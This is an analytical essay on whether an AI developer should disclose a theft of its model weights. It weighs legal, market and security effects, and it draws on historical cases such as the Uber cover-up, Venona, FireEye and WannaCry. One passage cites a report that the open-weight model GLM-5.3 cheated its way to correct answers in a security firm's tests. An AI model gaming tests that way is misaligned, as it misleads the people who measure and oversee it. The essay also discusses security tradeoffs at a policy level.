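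After a theft of weights, shareholders would have more to sue over than customers, who would have little unless the intruder had also reached their data. The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' liability, discusses a study of lasting share-price losses after cyber incidents and suggests that such findings could help shareholders who accuse a board of neglecting its duty to oversee risk. A developer that had publicly said its model could help build weapons would struggle to argue that protecting the weights was a minor matter.

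Customers might still leave. A business that sends its documents to a chatbot will wonder whether an intruder who reached the weights could read the documents too, and it can switch to another developer's model fairly easily. Government customers can stay even after a serious breach. In 2024 a US government review board sharply criticised Microsoft's security after Chinese hackers read senior officials' email, and federal agencies kept using Microsoft's products. But replacing Microsoft's software across a government is a huge job, whereas an agency using several AI models could drop one in weeks.

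Cyber insurance policies typically pay for investigators and lawyers but exclude the value of stolen intellectual property, which would be most of the loss. They also usually require the company to notify the insurer promptly. A developer that hides a theft from its insurer, or denies knowing of one when it renews the policy, could lose the cover it has paid for.

Rivals might use news of a theft to win customers, but it could hurt them too. Kamiya and colleagues found that the shares of other companies in the same industry fell by 0.37% over the three days around an attack and by 0.92% over eleven days. Investors seem to conclude that competitors could suffer the same kind of attack. That would be a reasonable conclusion in AI, where a few developers face the same spies. A rival that boasted about its security would also invite people to test it.

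### What a thief could earn

A developer might worry most about a thief selling access to the stolen model at a lower price. Banerjee argues that this would be unprofitable, because a state such as Russia lacks the chips and a developer that serves millions of customers can run the model more cheaply than a newcomer. Even if the thief had a better model than anything on sale, the developer could release its own best model and win back the market. Another state might pay more than $100 million for a private copy, though Banerjee doubts that the weights would be worth much to the buyer.

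The argument has gaps. The developer's prices have to help pay for research and training, but the thief only has to cover the cost of running the model. Fireworks and similar companies already sell access to models that others trained. Respectable customers and cloud companies would refuse to use or host a stolen model, but some buyers would have no other way to get it. OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell to customers in China or Russia, so they couldn't win those customers by cutting prices. Criminals might also pay extra for a version that never refuses a request, and the developer can't compete for their business. People already trade stolen access to AI models.

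Banerjee's remedy of releasing the best model also fails if the developer was holding it back because it was dangerous.

The largest commercial harm may come from a thief who uses the model privately instead of selling access to it. Banerjee describes a lagging country that steals an unreleased model able to speed up AI research fivefold and uses it to leap ahead. A rival company could also train its own models on the stolen model's answers (distillation) without sending the developer requests its staff might notice. The developer would lose part of its lead a year or two later and might never connect the loss with the theft.

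For a model already on sale, the developer's losses from the theft are probably modest and slow, but the danger to other people could be much greater. A company that weighed only its own interests would have little commercial reason to warn anyone.

### Yahoo and Uber

In late 2014 Yahoo's security team learned that Russian hackers had stolen data on hundreds of millions of accounts. The company disclosed the theft in September 2016, two months after agreeing to sell its main business to the phone company Verizon for $4.83 billion. Verizon then cut the price by $350 million, or about 7%. In 2018 the SEC fined what remained of Yahoo $35 million, and shareholders won an $80 million settlement.

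It's hard to say how much of Verizon's discount was due to Yahoo hiding the breach. The discount also covered a second, larger breach, which Yahoo hadn't known about and announced in December 2016. Verizon would probably have wanted some discount in any case. The SEC's $35 million fine was for concealment, because Yahoo had kept describing breaches to investors as something that might happen. The fine was less than a hundredth of the sale price.

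One Uber executive suffered more for concealing a breach than most of Yahoo's executives did. In November 2016 hackers took data on 57 million of Uber's riders and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and Joe Sullivan, the company's security chief, had recently testified to the agency. Sullivan's team paid the hackers $100,000 through the company's bug bounty programme and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. A new chief executive disclosed the breach a year later and dismissed Sullivan. Uber paid US states $148 million.

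In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

Sullivan was convicted under US law because he knew of a felony and took active steps to hide it, and because he kept the breach from an agency that was investigating the company. Copying a developer's weights without permission would almost certainly be a felony. An executive who merely didn't announce the theft would be fairly safe, but one who paid the thief to sign a false statement, deleted logs or misled a regulator would risk prosecution. A company that begins by saying nothing may later do some of these things to protect the secret.

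The case also changes the incentives of the people who decide whether to disclose. Kamiya and colleagues found that after attacks that exposed financial data, bonuses fell by about 5 percentage points as a share of chief executives' pay, but total pay did not change significantly. Disclosure therefore costs the average chief executive very little in pay, whereas a cover-up can lead to a criminal trial.

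Keeping a theft secret also tempts insiders to trade on it. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading when companies withheld news of an attack, but managers were less likely to trade when state law clearly required disclosure.

### How long would the secret last?

In 2016 the physicist David Robert Grimes published a formula for how long a conspiracy can survive. In a simple form, the chance that a secret has leaked is

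P = 1 − exp(−*pNt*),

where *p* is the chance that any one person reveals it in a year, *N* is the number of people who know and *t* is the number of years. Grimes estimated *p* from secrets that had come out, including the US National Security Agency's surveillance programme and the Tuskegee syphilis study, and used about 4 in a million as his most favourable figure for the conspirators.

If 1,000 people at an AI company knew of a theft, *pN* would be 0.004. The chance of a leak would be 0.4% in the first year and 2% over five years, and the secret would have a 50% chance of lasting about 170 years.

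Grimes's figure for *p*, the chance that any one person leaks a secret in a given year, can't be right for an AI company. The New York Times reported OpenAI's 2023 intrusion about 14 months after the staff heard of it. If 500 people knew, one leak in that time implies a *p* of roughly 1 in 600, some 400 times Grimes's figure. This estimate is too high as a general rule because it comes from a secret that got out, but Grimes's has the same bias and is still far lower.

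| People who know | Years | Leaked, with Grimes's *p* | Leaked, with *p* of 1 in 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.02% | 8% |
| 50 | 5 | 0.1% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.4% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 2% | over 99% |

Grimes's estimate of *p* is probably too low for an AI company. For the surveillance programme he counted roughly the agency's whole staff, though most of them can't have known about it, and a larger *N* gives a smaller *p*. Intelligence officers also risk prison if they talk, whereas an AI researcher mainly risks a job and can often find another quickly. Researchers move between rival laboratories and know one another socially, and reporters follow these companies closely. Some employees also think the public has a right to know about dangerous models.

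The formula also counts only leaks by insiders. A government, a supplier or the thief could reveal the theft too, however few employees know. If the chance of that were one in ten each year, the chance of exposure within five years for a secret shared by 50 people would rise from 34% to about 60%. Fifty is also a small number, because it has to include the security team, the outside investigators, the executives, the board and the lawyers, and other staff will start guessing when the company locks down access to its models.

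If a disclosed attack lowers a company's share price by 0.72% and a hidden one that is later exposed lowers it by 3.56%, hiding an attack costs less on average while the chance of exposure stays below about 20%. At the higher leak rate, and ignoring outsiders, the chance of exposure passes 20% in the third year for a secret known to 50 people and in about seven weeks for one known to 1,000. The true break-even point is probably higher than 20%, because the hidden attacks were worse and would also have cost more to disclose. Still, a developer that had told its whole staff would be unwise to expect the theft to stay secret for long.

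### What protects an employee who talks

Employees of listed companies can report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids the company to retaliate. The SEC also pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million, and its rules forbid companies, including private ones, to stop staff from contacting it. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's employee agreements did this. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

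Someone who reports a suspected crime can give trade secrets to an official or a lawyer in confidence without breaking US trade-secret law. This protection matters because details of how a model was stolen are often trade secrets.

None of these rules clearly protects an employee who goes to a newspaper, and most of them depend on a suspected breach of the law. If a private developer lawfully keeps a theft quiet, an employee who wants it disclosed may have no violation to report. California's protection for AI workers can apply without a violation, but it covers only certain staff and reports made to certain people. The EU's whistleblower directive, which extends to breaches of the AI Act, does protect some disclosures to the public, such as when the authorities have failed to act on a report or when the employee reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger.

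An American employee who wants to stay within the law will therefore usually go to an agency, and the theft may remain secret from everyone else. An employee who calls a reporter takes a much larger personal risk, but the leak about the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI suggests that some will take it.

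## What would an announcement tell the thief and other attackers?

The thief can read any public report of the theft, and so can other hackers, rival developers and anyone thinking of buying the stolen model. Each might learn something useful, which gives a developer or an intelligence service a security reason to stay quiet. The strength of that reason depends mostly on what the announcement contains and whether the intruder still has access when it comes out.

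### What the thief learns

A thief who has copied a model's weights may not know whether anyone noticed. An announcement would reveal that someone did, and its details could help the thief further. If the developer gives the date it detected the intrusion, the thief can try to work out what set off the alarm and avoid it next time. If the developer describes one way in and the thief used two, the thief knows the other may still be open.

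Reassuring statements can help a thief too. If the Fireworks intruder had already taken customers' models when the company said it had no evidence of this, the intruder could have learned from the statement that investigators had not yet found the theft.

But thieves often find out that they have been detected before the public learns of the theft. In 2016 Russian military intelligence officers broke into the networks of the Democratic National Committee and the party's committee for House elections. According to the US indictment of 2018, on 31 May one of the officers was looking up what the committees' security firm, CrowdStrike, had published about their malware, and on 1 June they tried to delete traces of their presence. The national committee did not announce the breach until 14 June. The officers did react to the announcement, because it blamed the Russian government. They invented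 a lone Romanian hacker, Guccifer 2.0, to claim responsibility.

A developer that shuts an intruder out also reveals that it has found the intrusion, since stolen passwords stop working and hidden software stops responding. After that, the thief learns little about the developer's own network from a public statement. The statement could still do harm if someone is watching the thief from elsewhere, such as an intelligence service reading the thief's messages, because a thief who hears that the victim knows who has the model has good reason to change phones, servers and routines.

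### What other attackers learn

On 2 March 2021 Microsoft announced that Chinese hackers were exploiting flaws in its Exchange email software, and released fixes. Eight days later the security firm ESET had counted at least ten hacking groups using the same flaws. Some had started before the announcement, but others started afterwards, when many organisations had not yet installed the fixes.

An AI developer is in a better position than Microsoft was, because most of the systems that need repairing are its own and it can fix them before announcing the theft. The extra danger from the announcement is roughly the number of attackers it attracts multiplied by each one's chance of getting in, which falls as repairs go on. The main exception is a flaw in software that other laboratories also use, where the developer has to wait for the supplier to fix it.

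Some weaknesses take much longer to fix than others. A developer can replace a password in an hour, but may need months to reduce the number of employees and machines that can reach the weights. An attacker who hears only that someone stole a model learns that such a theft is possible, which the better intelligence services probably assumed already.

News of a theft might also give other governments a motive to steal a model. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), studied how the United States handled evidence that other countries were seeking nuclear weapons. They argue that publicity can weaken a rule, because a government that learns that many others are breaking it expects less shame for doing the same, and a government that feels threatened by a particular violation may break the rule to defend itself. American officials tended to share what they knew unless they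 thought a country's nuclear progress was irreversible and expected other countries to respond by seeking nuclear weapons too.

Nobody can undo the copying of a model either, so the same worry could apply. But Carnegie and Carson also say that publicity has no meaningful effect where governments already assume violations are common, as they surely do with spying on technology companies. Fear of a rival that now has a leading model is the more plausible motive, and it arises only if people learn which country has the model.

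### What buyers and rivals learn

Someone selling a stolen frontier model has to prove that it's genuine without handing it over. A buyer can ask to try it, but the seller might be secretly passing the questions to the developer's own service and returning the answers. A careful buyer could insist on a trial on a machine disconnected from the internet. An announcement that someone has taken a complete copy of the model would make the offer more believable without the seller having to do anything.

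Suppose a buyer would pay $100 million for a genuine copy but thinks an offer has only a 2% chance of being real. The offer is then worth about $2 million to the buyer. If an announcement raises that chance to 20%, the offer is worth about $20 million. These numbers are illustrative, and the announcement would also prompt fraudsters to offer fakes, which would lower the chance again.

Confirming that stolen material is real doesn't guarantee that it will sell. In August 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers put hacking tools from the US National Security Agency up for auction and published samples. Within days Cisco confirmed that some of them exploited flaws in its products. By October the bids came to less than two bitcoins, or roughly $1,000. The auction's rules also discouraged bidding, because losing bidders forfeited their money.

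An announcement might matter more to a thief who doesn't know what they have. Criminals who copy everything within reach could end up with an enormous file that has an uninformative name. News that a frontier model had been stolen would give them a reason to check what they took.

Rivals would learn the most from an announcement if the stolen model were unreleased. To explain why the theft is dangerous, the developer would have to say something about what the model can do, and rivals would then know that such an ability is achievable. If the developer also gave the size of the stolen file, rivals could estimate the size of the model. Developers often store each weight in one or two bytes, so a two-terabyte file suggests one to two trillion weights. Rivals would learn little about a model already on sale, because they can run their own tests on it.

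The developer can limit what attackers learn by leaving out the model's name, its abilities and the size of the file. Rules on half-truths give a listed developer less freedom to be vague, although an Item 1.05 filing may omit technical details that would hamper the developer's response.

### Proof that gives away its source

Governments have long faced this problem with intelligence. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), call it a disclosure dilemma. It arises only when a government would gain from sharing what it knows, typically by showing that a rival has broken an international rule, but others could use the information to change their behaviour in ways that harm that government. Carnegie and Carson call this harm an adaptation cost. After Germany released drone photographs during the wars in the former Yugoslavia, for example, Serbian leaders were able to have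 mass graves destroyed and the evidence scattered.

A government may knowingly accept this harm to its intelligence collection. In 1962 the United States published photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. In a draft chapter of their book, Carnegie and Carson write that the disclosure greatly increased support for President Kennedy at home and showed that the Soviet Union had broken a pledge. They also quote a March 1963 memo in which the CIA director accepted that the disclosures had impaired intelligence collection.

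Carnegie and Carson doubt that the obvious compromise of publishing the conclusion without the evidence would work, because governments and companies have reasons to lie and audiences discount claims they can't check. Evidence is persuasive partly because it reveals how someone obtained it, and protecting the source requires keeping that secret.

The disclosure dilemma is much worse for some claims about a stolen model than for others. A developer that announces the loss of its best model is admitting something embarrassing and expensive, so most people would believe it without seeing the logs. It has more reason to mislead people about the culprit, since losing a model to a foreign intelligence service sounds better than losing it to a teenager. People would want evidence for that claim, and the best evidence may belong to an intelligence service that doesn't want to reveal it. So the dilemma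 is mainly a reason to withhold attribution, and only a weak reason to hide the theft.

A trusted body can sometimes examine the evidence in private and publish only its findings. After the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia wrote rules to protect confidential information, the United States gave it intelligence that helped to indict Slobodan Milošević and other leaders. Such a body needs a reputation for keeping secrets, and Carnegie and Carson warn that governments can still choose which secrets to give it. For AI developers, Mitch and colleagues suggest that intelligence agencies could write "tearlines", declassified extracts that describe the signs of a threat without revealing the source. A tearline could help a laboratory's security staff, but it wouldn't convince a sceptical public or a foreign government.

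### Venona

Carnegie and Carson note that disclosure does little harm if the other side can't adapt or already knows about the source. US officials had to judge whether either was true during Venona, an Army project, begun in February 1943, to decipher Soviet telegrams. The Soviet Union had used some of its single-use code pages twice, which let American analysts read part of the traffic. They eventually translated about 3,000 messages, according to the National Security Agency's *Venona Story* (2019). Many mentioned Americans spying for Moscow, usually under cover names.

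The Army shared the results with the FBI on the condition that the FBI never reveal that analysts had solved the messages, or use them in court (Hatch 2022, *VENONA*). Agents had to treat the messages as leads and find other evidence. This could work. The messages pointed to Judith Coplon, a Justice Department employee, and when surveillance turned up nothing, the FBI planted a fake secret document for her to find. Agents arrested her in March 1949 as she was passing information to a Russian who worked at the United Nations. Courts later overturned her convictions on procedural grounds.

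The condition also let spies escape. *Secrecy*, the 1997 report of a US commission led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, describes several cases. By 1950 the FBI knew that Theodore Hall, a young physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb, had spied for the Soviet Union, but the government never tried him, apparently because a trial could have exposed Venona. In April 1951 a message identified the British diplomat Donald Maclean. Officials put him under surveillance to collect evidence they could use openly, but he fled to Moscow in May.

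By then the Soviet Union had known about the project for years. William Weisband, a Soviet agent, worked in the Russian section of the Army's code-breaking headquarters from 1945 until his arrest in 1950. Kim Philby, another Soviet agent, received summaries of the translations as Britain's intelligence liaison in Washington. The CIA wasn't officially briefed until 1953, and the public wasn't told until July 1995. In the meantime, Americans argued bitterly over whether Alger Hiss, a former State Department official, had been a Soviet spy, and Senator Joseph McCarthy and others accused innocent people along with guilty ones.

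*The Perils of Keeping Secrets*, in Issues in Science and Technology, concludes that there was no valid security reason for withholding the evidence on Hiss. This is largely convincing, though a little too strong for the early years, when Moscow knew that Americans were reading its telegrams but probably didn't know which ones, so it couldn't be sure which agents were in danger.

Publishing the Venona messages might not have put many more spies in prison either. The Nation's *Cables Coming in From the Cold*, by sceptics of their reliability, quotes a 1956 memo by Alan Belmont, a senior FBI official. He expected defence lawyers to object that the messages were hearsay, and he noted that they were full of gaps and that many identifications were tentative. The FBI had once matched the cover name "Antenna", which turned out to be Julius Rosenberg's, to another man who was the right age, had attended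 the right college, had worked for the Army's Signal Corps and, like Rosenberg, had a wife named Ethel.

The silence therefore probably did the most harm to public debate. Officials had a good reason for secrecy in 1948, but that reason had become much weaker by the early 1950s. According to *Secrecy*, none of the main people involved seems ever to have doubted the decision. An intelligence service that learned of a model theft from intercepted messages could make the same mistake. The "Antenna" mix-up also shows the risk of naming a culprit quickly.

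### Watching an intruder or throwing them out

Security teams that find an intruder may watch for days or weeks to find every way in before closing any, because an intruder who loses one route will fall back on the others. CrowdStrike worked on the Democratic committees' networks for about a month before shutting the Russian officers out in June 2016, and according to their indictment one piece of malware survived until October.

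Watching an intruder requires secrecy. The intruder may be reading the company's messages, as OpenAI's was in 2023, so the team has to talk over separate channels, and even an email to all staff could reveal the plan. Leaving the intruder in place is also risky. A 2012 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology warned that the intruder could reach more systems, and that the victim might be liable if the intruder used the victim's machines against others.

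Watching the intruder is much less useful once the weights have left, because the main loss has already happened and the intruder can go on to take research notes, code or the next model. If the transfer is still running, the case for stopping it immediately is even stronger, since a partial file may be useless. A short wait could help the police find and seize the server that holds the copy, but this won't work if the thief has made another copy. So a developer should usually need to avoid alerting the intruder for days, or perhaps a few weeks if the network is complicated.

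An intelligence service watching the thief's network might see where the model runs and who uses it, and those observations could stay valuable for years. The service may therefore want the theft kept secret long after the developer is ready to disclose it.

### What can be said at each stage

The table covers only what an announcement would give away to attackers. A developer may have other reasons to say more or less.

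| Stage | Fairly safe to publish | Better held back |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder still has access | Nothing | Everything, including the fact that anyone has noticed |
| Access closed, repairs under way | That a theft happened, and that the known routes are closed | The way in, how and when the developer noticed, the name and size of an unreleased model |
| Repairs finished | Rough dates, the general kind of weakness, the name of a released model | Detection methods still in use, flaws that other companies haven't fixed |
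| Culprit known from the developer's own evidence | The culprit's name and a summary of the evidence | Details that would help the culprit avoid detection next time |
| Culprit known only from a secret source | The theft itself, if the developer has its own evidence | The culprit's name, unless the government accepts losing the source |

The last row is the hardest to apply, because the developer may have found its own evidence only after an intelligence service told it where to look. It can then truthfully announce the theft based on its logs, much as the FBI used Venona to find evidence it could show in court. The thief might still wonder why the developer searched those logs, but the developer can make the reason harder to guess by not saying when the search began or what prompted it.

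## Who could act on a warning that a model had been stolen?

Attackers learn something from any announcement of a theft, so the case for making one depends partly on whether other people can use the news to protect themselves. Several groups could, but most of them would benefit more from a private notice with technical details than from a public statement without them.

### What each recipient could do

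Rival laboratories have the simplest task. The victim can send them its indicators of compromise, and their security teams can search their logs for the same traces, often within days. Only a few companies build frontier models, and several already exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, so the victim can warn them without telling the public.

Cloud companies could look for the copy running on their machines, but this would be hard. If the thief stored the file unaltered, a search for its digital fingerprint (a short code computed from the contents) would find it, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. A two-terabyte model fits on 11 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, a tiny part of what a large cloud company runs, and contracts and encryption limit how closely the company can inspect its customers' work. Cloud companies would have a much better chance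 if the developer or the police could give them an account name, a payment card or a network address, and if the thief didn't know about the search. Sites such as Hugging Face could also watch for uploads that match the file.

Software makers could fix flaws before the thief finds them, which matters most if the stolen model is good at hacking. The developer still has the model and can use it to look for flaws in widely used browsers and operating systems, then report them to the companies responsible. It could also give those companies access to the model, and it could do both without a public statement.

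Hospitals, power companies and other operators could install fixes sooner and take old machines off the internet. There are far too many of them to notify confidentially, but a national cybersecurity agency can urge everyone to install a particular update without mentioning the theft.

After a warning, companies that make DNA to order could screen orders more strictly and hold doubtful ones for longer. Many already compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences and check who their customers are. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A thief's copy would lack most of those safeguards. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a trade body, could pass a private notice to its members, but it has no power over companies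 that haven't joined.

| Recipient | Possible action | What it needs to know | Is a private notice enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival laboratories | Search for the same intruder | Indicators of compromise | Yes |
| Cloud companies and model-sharing sites | Find the copy, close accounts, block uploads | File fingerprint, suspect accounts | Yes, and secrecy helps |
| Software makers | Find and fix flaws sooner | The flaws the model can find, or access to the model | Yes |
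| Infrastructure operators | Install fixes sooner, disconnect old machines | Which fixes to install first | Only for the largest |
| DNA synthesis companies | Screen orders and customers more strictly | That the model could help make a biological weapon | Mostly |

### FireEye's stolen tools

On 8 December 2020 the American security company FireEye announced that hackers, whom it believed to be working for a state, had stolen the software tools it used to test its customers' defences. The same day it published more than 300 countermeasures, including rules that let security products recognise the tools. It also listed 16 known flaws that organisations should fix first. None of the tools relied on a flaw that the makers of the affected software didn't already know about.

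Nobody has publicly traced a major attack to the stolen tools. The countermeasures may have made the tools useless, or the thieves, who were clearly capable without them, may never have needed them.

FireEye's investigation mattered more than the countermeasures. FireEye found that the hackers had got in through a tampered update to SolarWinds' network software, and announced this on 13 December. The US government ordered its civilian agencies to disconnect the software almost immediately, and later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies among the victims. FireEye's shares fell by about 13% the day after the first announcement but had more than recovered by the end of the month.

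An AI developer couldn't publish countermeasures like FireEye's. FireEye's tools were finished programs that security products could recognise, whereas a model can write a new program for each attack. The nearest equivalent would be a list of the flaws that the model can find. But a developer that traced the theft to a supplier, as FireEye did, could help every other customer of that supplier, whatever the thief had taken.

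### WannaCry

According to former officials who spoke to the Washington Post, the US National Security Agency (NSA) privately warned Microsoft in early 2017 about the Windows flaw behind EternalBlue, one of its most powerful hacking tools. The Shadow Brokers had put the agency's tools up for auction some months earlier. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April.

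On 12 May, 59 days after the fix, WannaCry used the flaw to spread by itself, locking up files and demanding payment. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted about a third of the trusts that run National Health Service hospitals and other services, forcing them to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. On 27 June a second attack, NotPetya, spread partly through the same flaw and caused damage that the White House later put at about $10 billion.

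Without the warning, Microsoft might have learned of the flaw only when the tool was already public. Many organisations were still exposed because they hadn't installed the fix, or ran versions of Windows so old that Microsoft no longer supplied free fixes for them.

There is only weak evidence that a public explanation in March would have prevented the attack. Microsoft rated the fix critical but didn't say that thieves had a working tool that exploited the flaw, so a busy administrator had little reason to install it before other critical fixes. Yet a great many computers were still exposed four weeks after the tool's existence became public on 14 April. Britain's National Audit Office found that the health service's digital agency had sent alerts about the fix in March and April, but that the health department had no formal way of checking whether local organisations had followed such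 advice. An agency able to check whether hospitals had installed the fix would probably have done more than publicity to prevent the attack.

### How long would a thief have something special?

A stolen model adds danger only until open-weight models catch up with it. After that, the same danger would exist without the theft.

By June 2026, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help with hacking, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

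Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones differ with the ability measured. Epoch AI, a research group, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general ability index. The UK's AI Security Institute tested hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On short, separate tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

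Newer results conflict on whether the gap is still closing. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) places it level with the closed models of six to seven months before. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic staff, suggests a shorter gap. It rates GLM-5.3 as similar at building complete attacks to Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model Anthropic announced in April. In a test using flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Chance could easily account for a difference that small.

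Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for tight control of such models, so its account needs some independent support. Tests by the security firm Irregular provide a little. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios, completing three and failing ten. This was the best result the firm had recorded for an open-weight model.

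The lag can also be much longer for a particular skill. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that when CAISI and AISI jointly tested a later open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, it was far behind the leading American models at building attacks. AISI warns against applying its results to abilities other than hacking. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for help with biological weapons. The lag there could be longer if the companies that publish their models filter dangerous material out of the training data.

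The lag is counted from a closed model's release, so a thief who takes an unreleased model gets extra time. Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March 2027 that someone has just copied one of its models, and warns everyone the same day. The table covers lags of four and seven months.

| Stolen model | Time left with a 4-month lag | Time left with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Released on 1 September 2026 | None | 1 month |
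| Released on 1 January 2027 | 2 months | 5 months |
| Planned for release on 1 June 2027 | 7 months | 10 months |

Each month the developer takes to detect the theft or issue the warning reduces these figures by a month. A warning about the model released in January could come too late for anyone who needs two months to make repairs, and WannaCry's victims took longer than that. A warning about the unreleased model leaves time to find flaws, fix them and install the fixes.

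These figures are rough. The thief could train the copy further and keep it ahead for longer. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, the lag would grow. If the thief published the copy, the lag for that model would disappear immediately, and a warning would be urgent for everybody.

A thief also gains less from stealing a released model than the table suggests, because anyone can already use the original through the developer's service. The copy adds only what the developer's safeguards would have blocked. That can still be a lot, particularly if the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

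### A race against the thief

AISI describes the lag between the best closed models and open-weight models as preparation time. Defenders with access to the closed models can use it to get ready before the same abilities spread without safeguards. A thief who takes a closed model doesn't have to wait out the lag, and defenders who haven't heard about the theft will keep planning as if they had months.

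Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a way to estimate what that mistake costs. In this model of AI release, a developer lets chosen defenders use a model before everyone else. The head start protects them only if they finish putting their defences in place before adversaries get an equivalent model and before the public release. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ per month, adversaries get an equivalent at a rate of λ, and the public release comes after τ months, the chance that the defenders win is

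P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Suppose defenders need three months on average to prepare (μ = 1/3) and have five months before the release. In Commey's baseline, a sophisticated adversary takes about a year to get an equivalent model, and the defenders have a 71% chance of being ready first. If the adversary instead steals the model and needs a month on average to put it to use (λ = 1), the defenders' chance falls to 25%. If a warning then persuades them to work twice as fast (μ = 2/3), their chance rises to 40%.

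In this example, a warning recovers about a third of what the theft took away. The speeds are illustrative, and the formula assumes the two sides work independently at constant rates. A defender that couldn't speed up would gain nothing from the warning.

Commey's argument also supports giving more defenders access to the model after a theft. Withholding a model protects people only from those who can't get it some other way. The thief already has it, so giving trusted defenders access doesn't help the thief, and withholding it only holds the defenders back. Publishing the weights, however, would also give the model to criminals who don't have a copy.

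### What happened when defenders had a head start

Project Glasswing is the best evidence on how much access to a frontier model helps defenders. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that 12 launch partners, itself included, would use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own and open-source software. Many had already had access to the model for several weeks. IBM joined in May, and in June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) reports that one partner, Mozilla, fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, about ten times as many as it had found with Anthropic's previous model.

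Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared the 13 named firms with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using its models. Mosk counted the publicly recorded software flaws in each firm's products every month from October 2025 to September 2026, and measured how the gap between the two groups changed after the 13 firms officially joined the project.

Their disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more flaws per firm each month on top of about 29. Disclosures of the flaws that could do the most damage increased the most, rising about two and a half times. The same comparison with a made-up launch date a year earlier showed no effect. The firms that received reports of flaws took no longer to fix them.

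The size of the effect depends on the comparison. Against 26 large firms outside China, the increase was only about 40%, although that comparison had to stop in May because some of those firms might have gained access after that. Chinese firms are smaller and disclose flaws under different rules. Anthropic also chose some of the world's largest software makers as partners, and they have security teams that most companies lack. Access probably helped, but a small software maker shouldn't expect its results to more than double.

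More disclosures don't necessarily mean fewer attacks. The share of the 13 firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, but the number exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month. Mosk attributes this to extra flaws that attackers weren't using, which lowered the share without affecting the attacks. Attacks are rare enough that a moderate rise or fall could go undetected. Mosk also couldn't see whether users had installed the fixes, the step at which the response to EternalBlue failed.

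The head start took time to have its full effect. Relative to the Chinese firms, disclosures were up by roughly 43% in March, when partners had early access, 27% in April and 68% in May, and by even more in most later months. If a developer offered access only after discovering a theft, much of the benefit might not arrive until more than halfway through a four-month lag. *The Oracle's Gambit*, a game-theoretic model of the same release, puts the ideal head start for defenders at about 168 days. That would have lasted until 22 September if counted from the announcement, but GLM-5.3 came out in August. The partners' early access made up at least some of the difference.

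Fixes can also help attackers, because comparing the old and new versions of a program shows where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. The model built working attacks on six recent releases, with computing costs of about $1,000 per release. The attacks could read files on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious web page. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview turned 18 Firefox fixes into eight working attacks.

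A warning that leads to a rush of fixes could therefore make things worse for people who are slow to install them. Mosk found no sign of this among the Glasswing firms, but most of the flaws Mosk analysed became public before GLM-5.3 was available. The developer and the software makers can reduce the danger by shipping each fix when they publish it.

### Warnings that nobody can use

Critics of public warnings can point to the colour-coded terrorism alerts that the US government introduced in 2002. The level never fell below yellow, the middle of five, and a change of colour gave ordinary people almost no guidance on what to do. In 2011 the government replaced the system with alerts that describe a particular threat and have an expiry date.

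An announcement that only said someone had stolen a powerful AI model would have the same weakness. People might stop using safe AI services, or fall for criminals offering protection against the stolen model. Organisations already have more security news than they can handle. Mosk's data contain 176,384 publicly recorded software flaws from January 2024 to October 2026, about 170 a day, and attackers exploited only about 1% of them within two or three months. Telling a hospital which three fixes to install this week could help it a great deal, while telling it to install fixes faster would add little.

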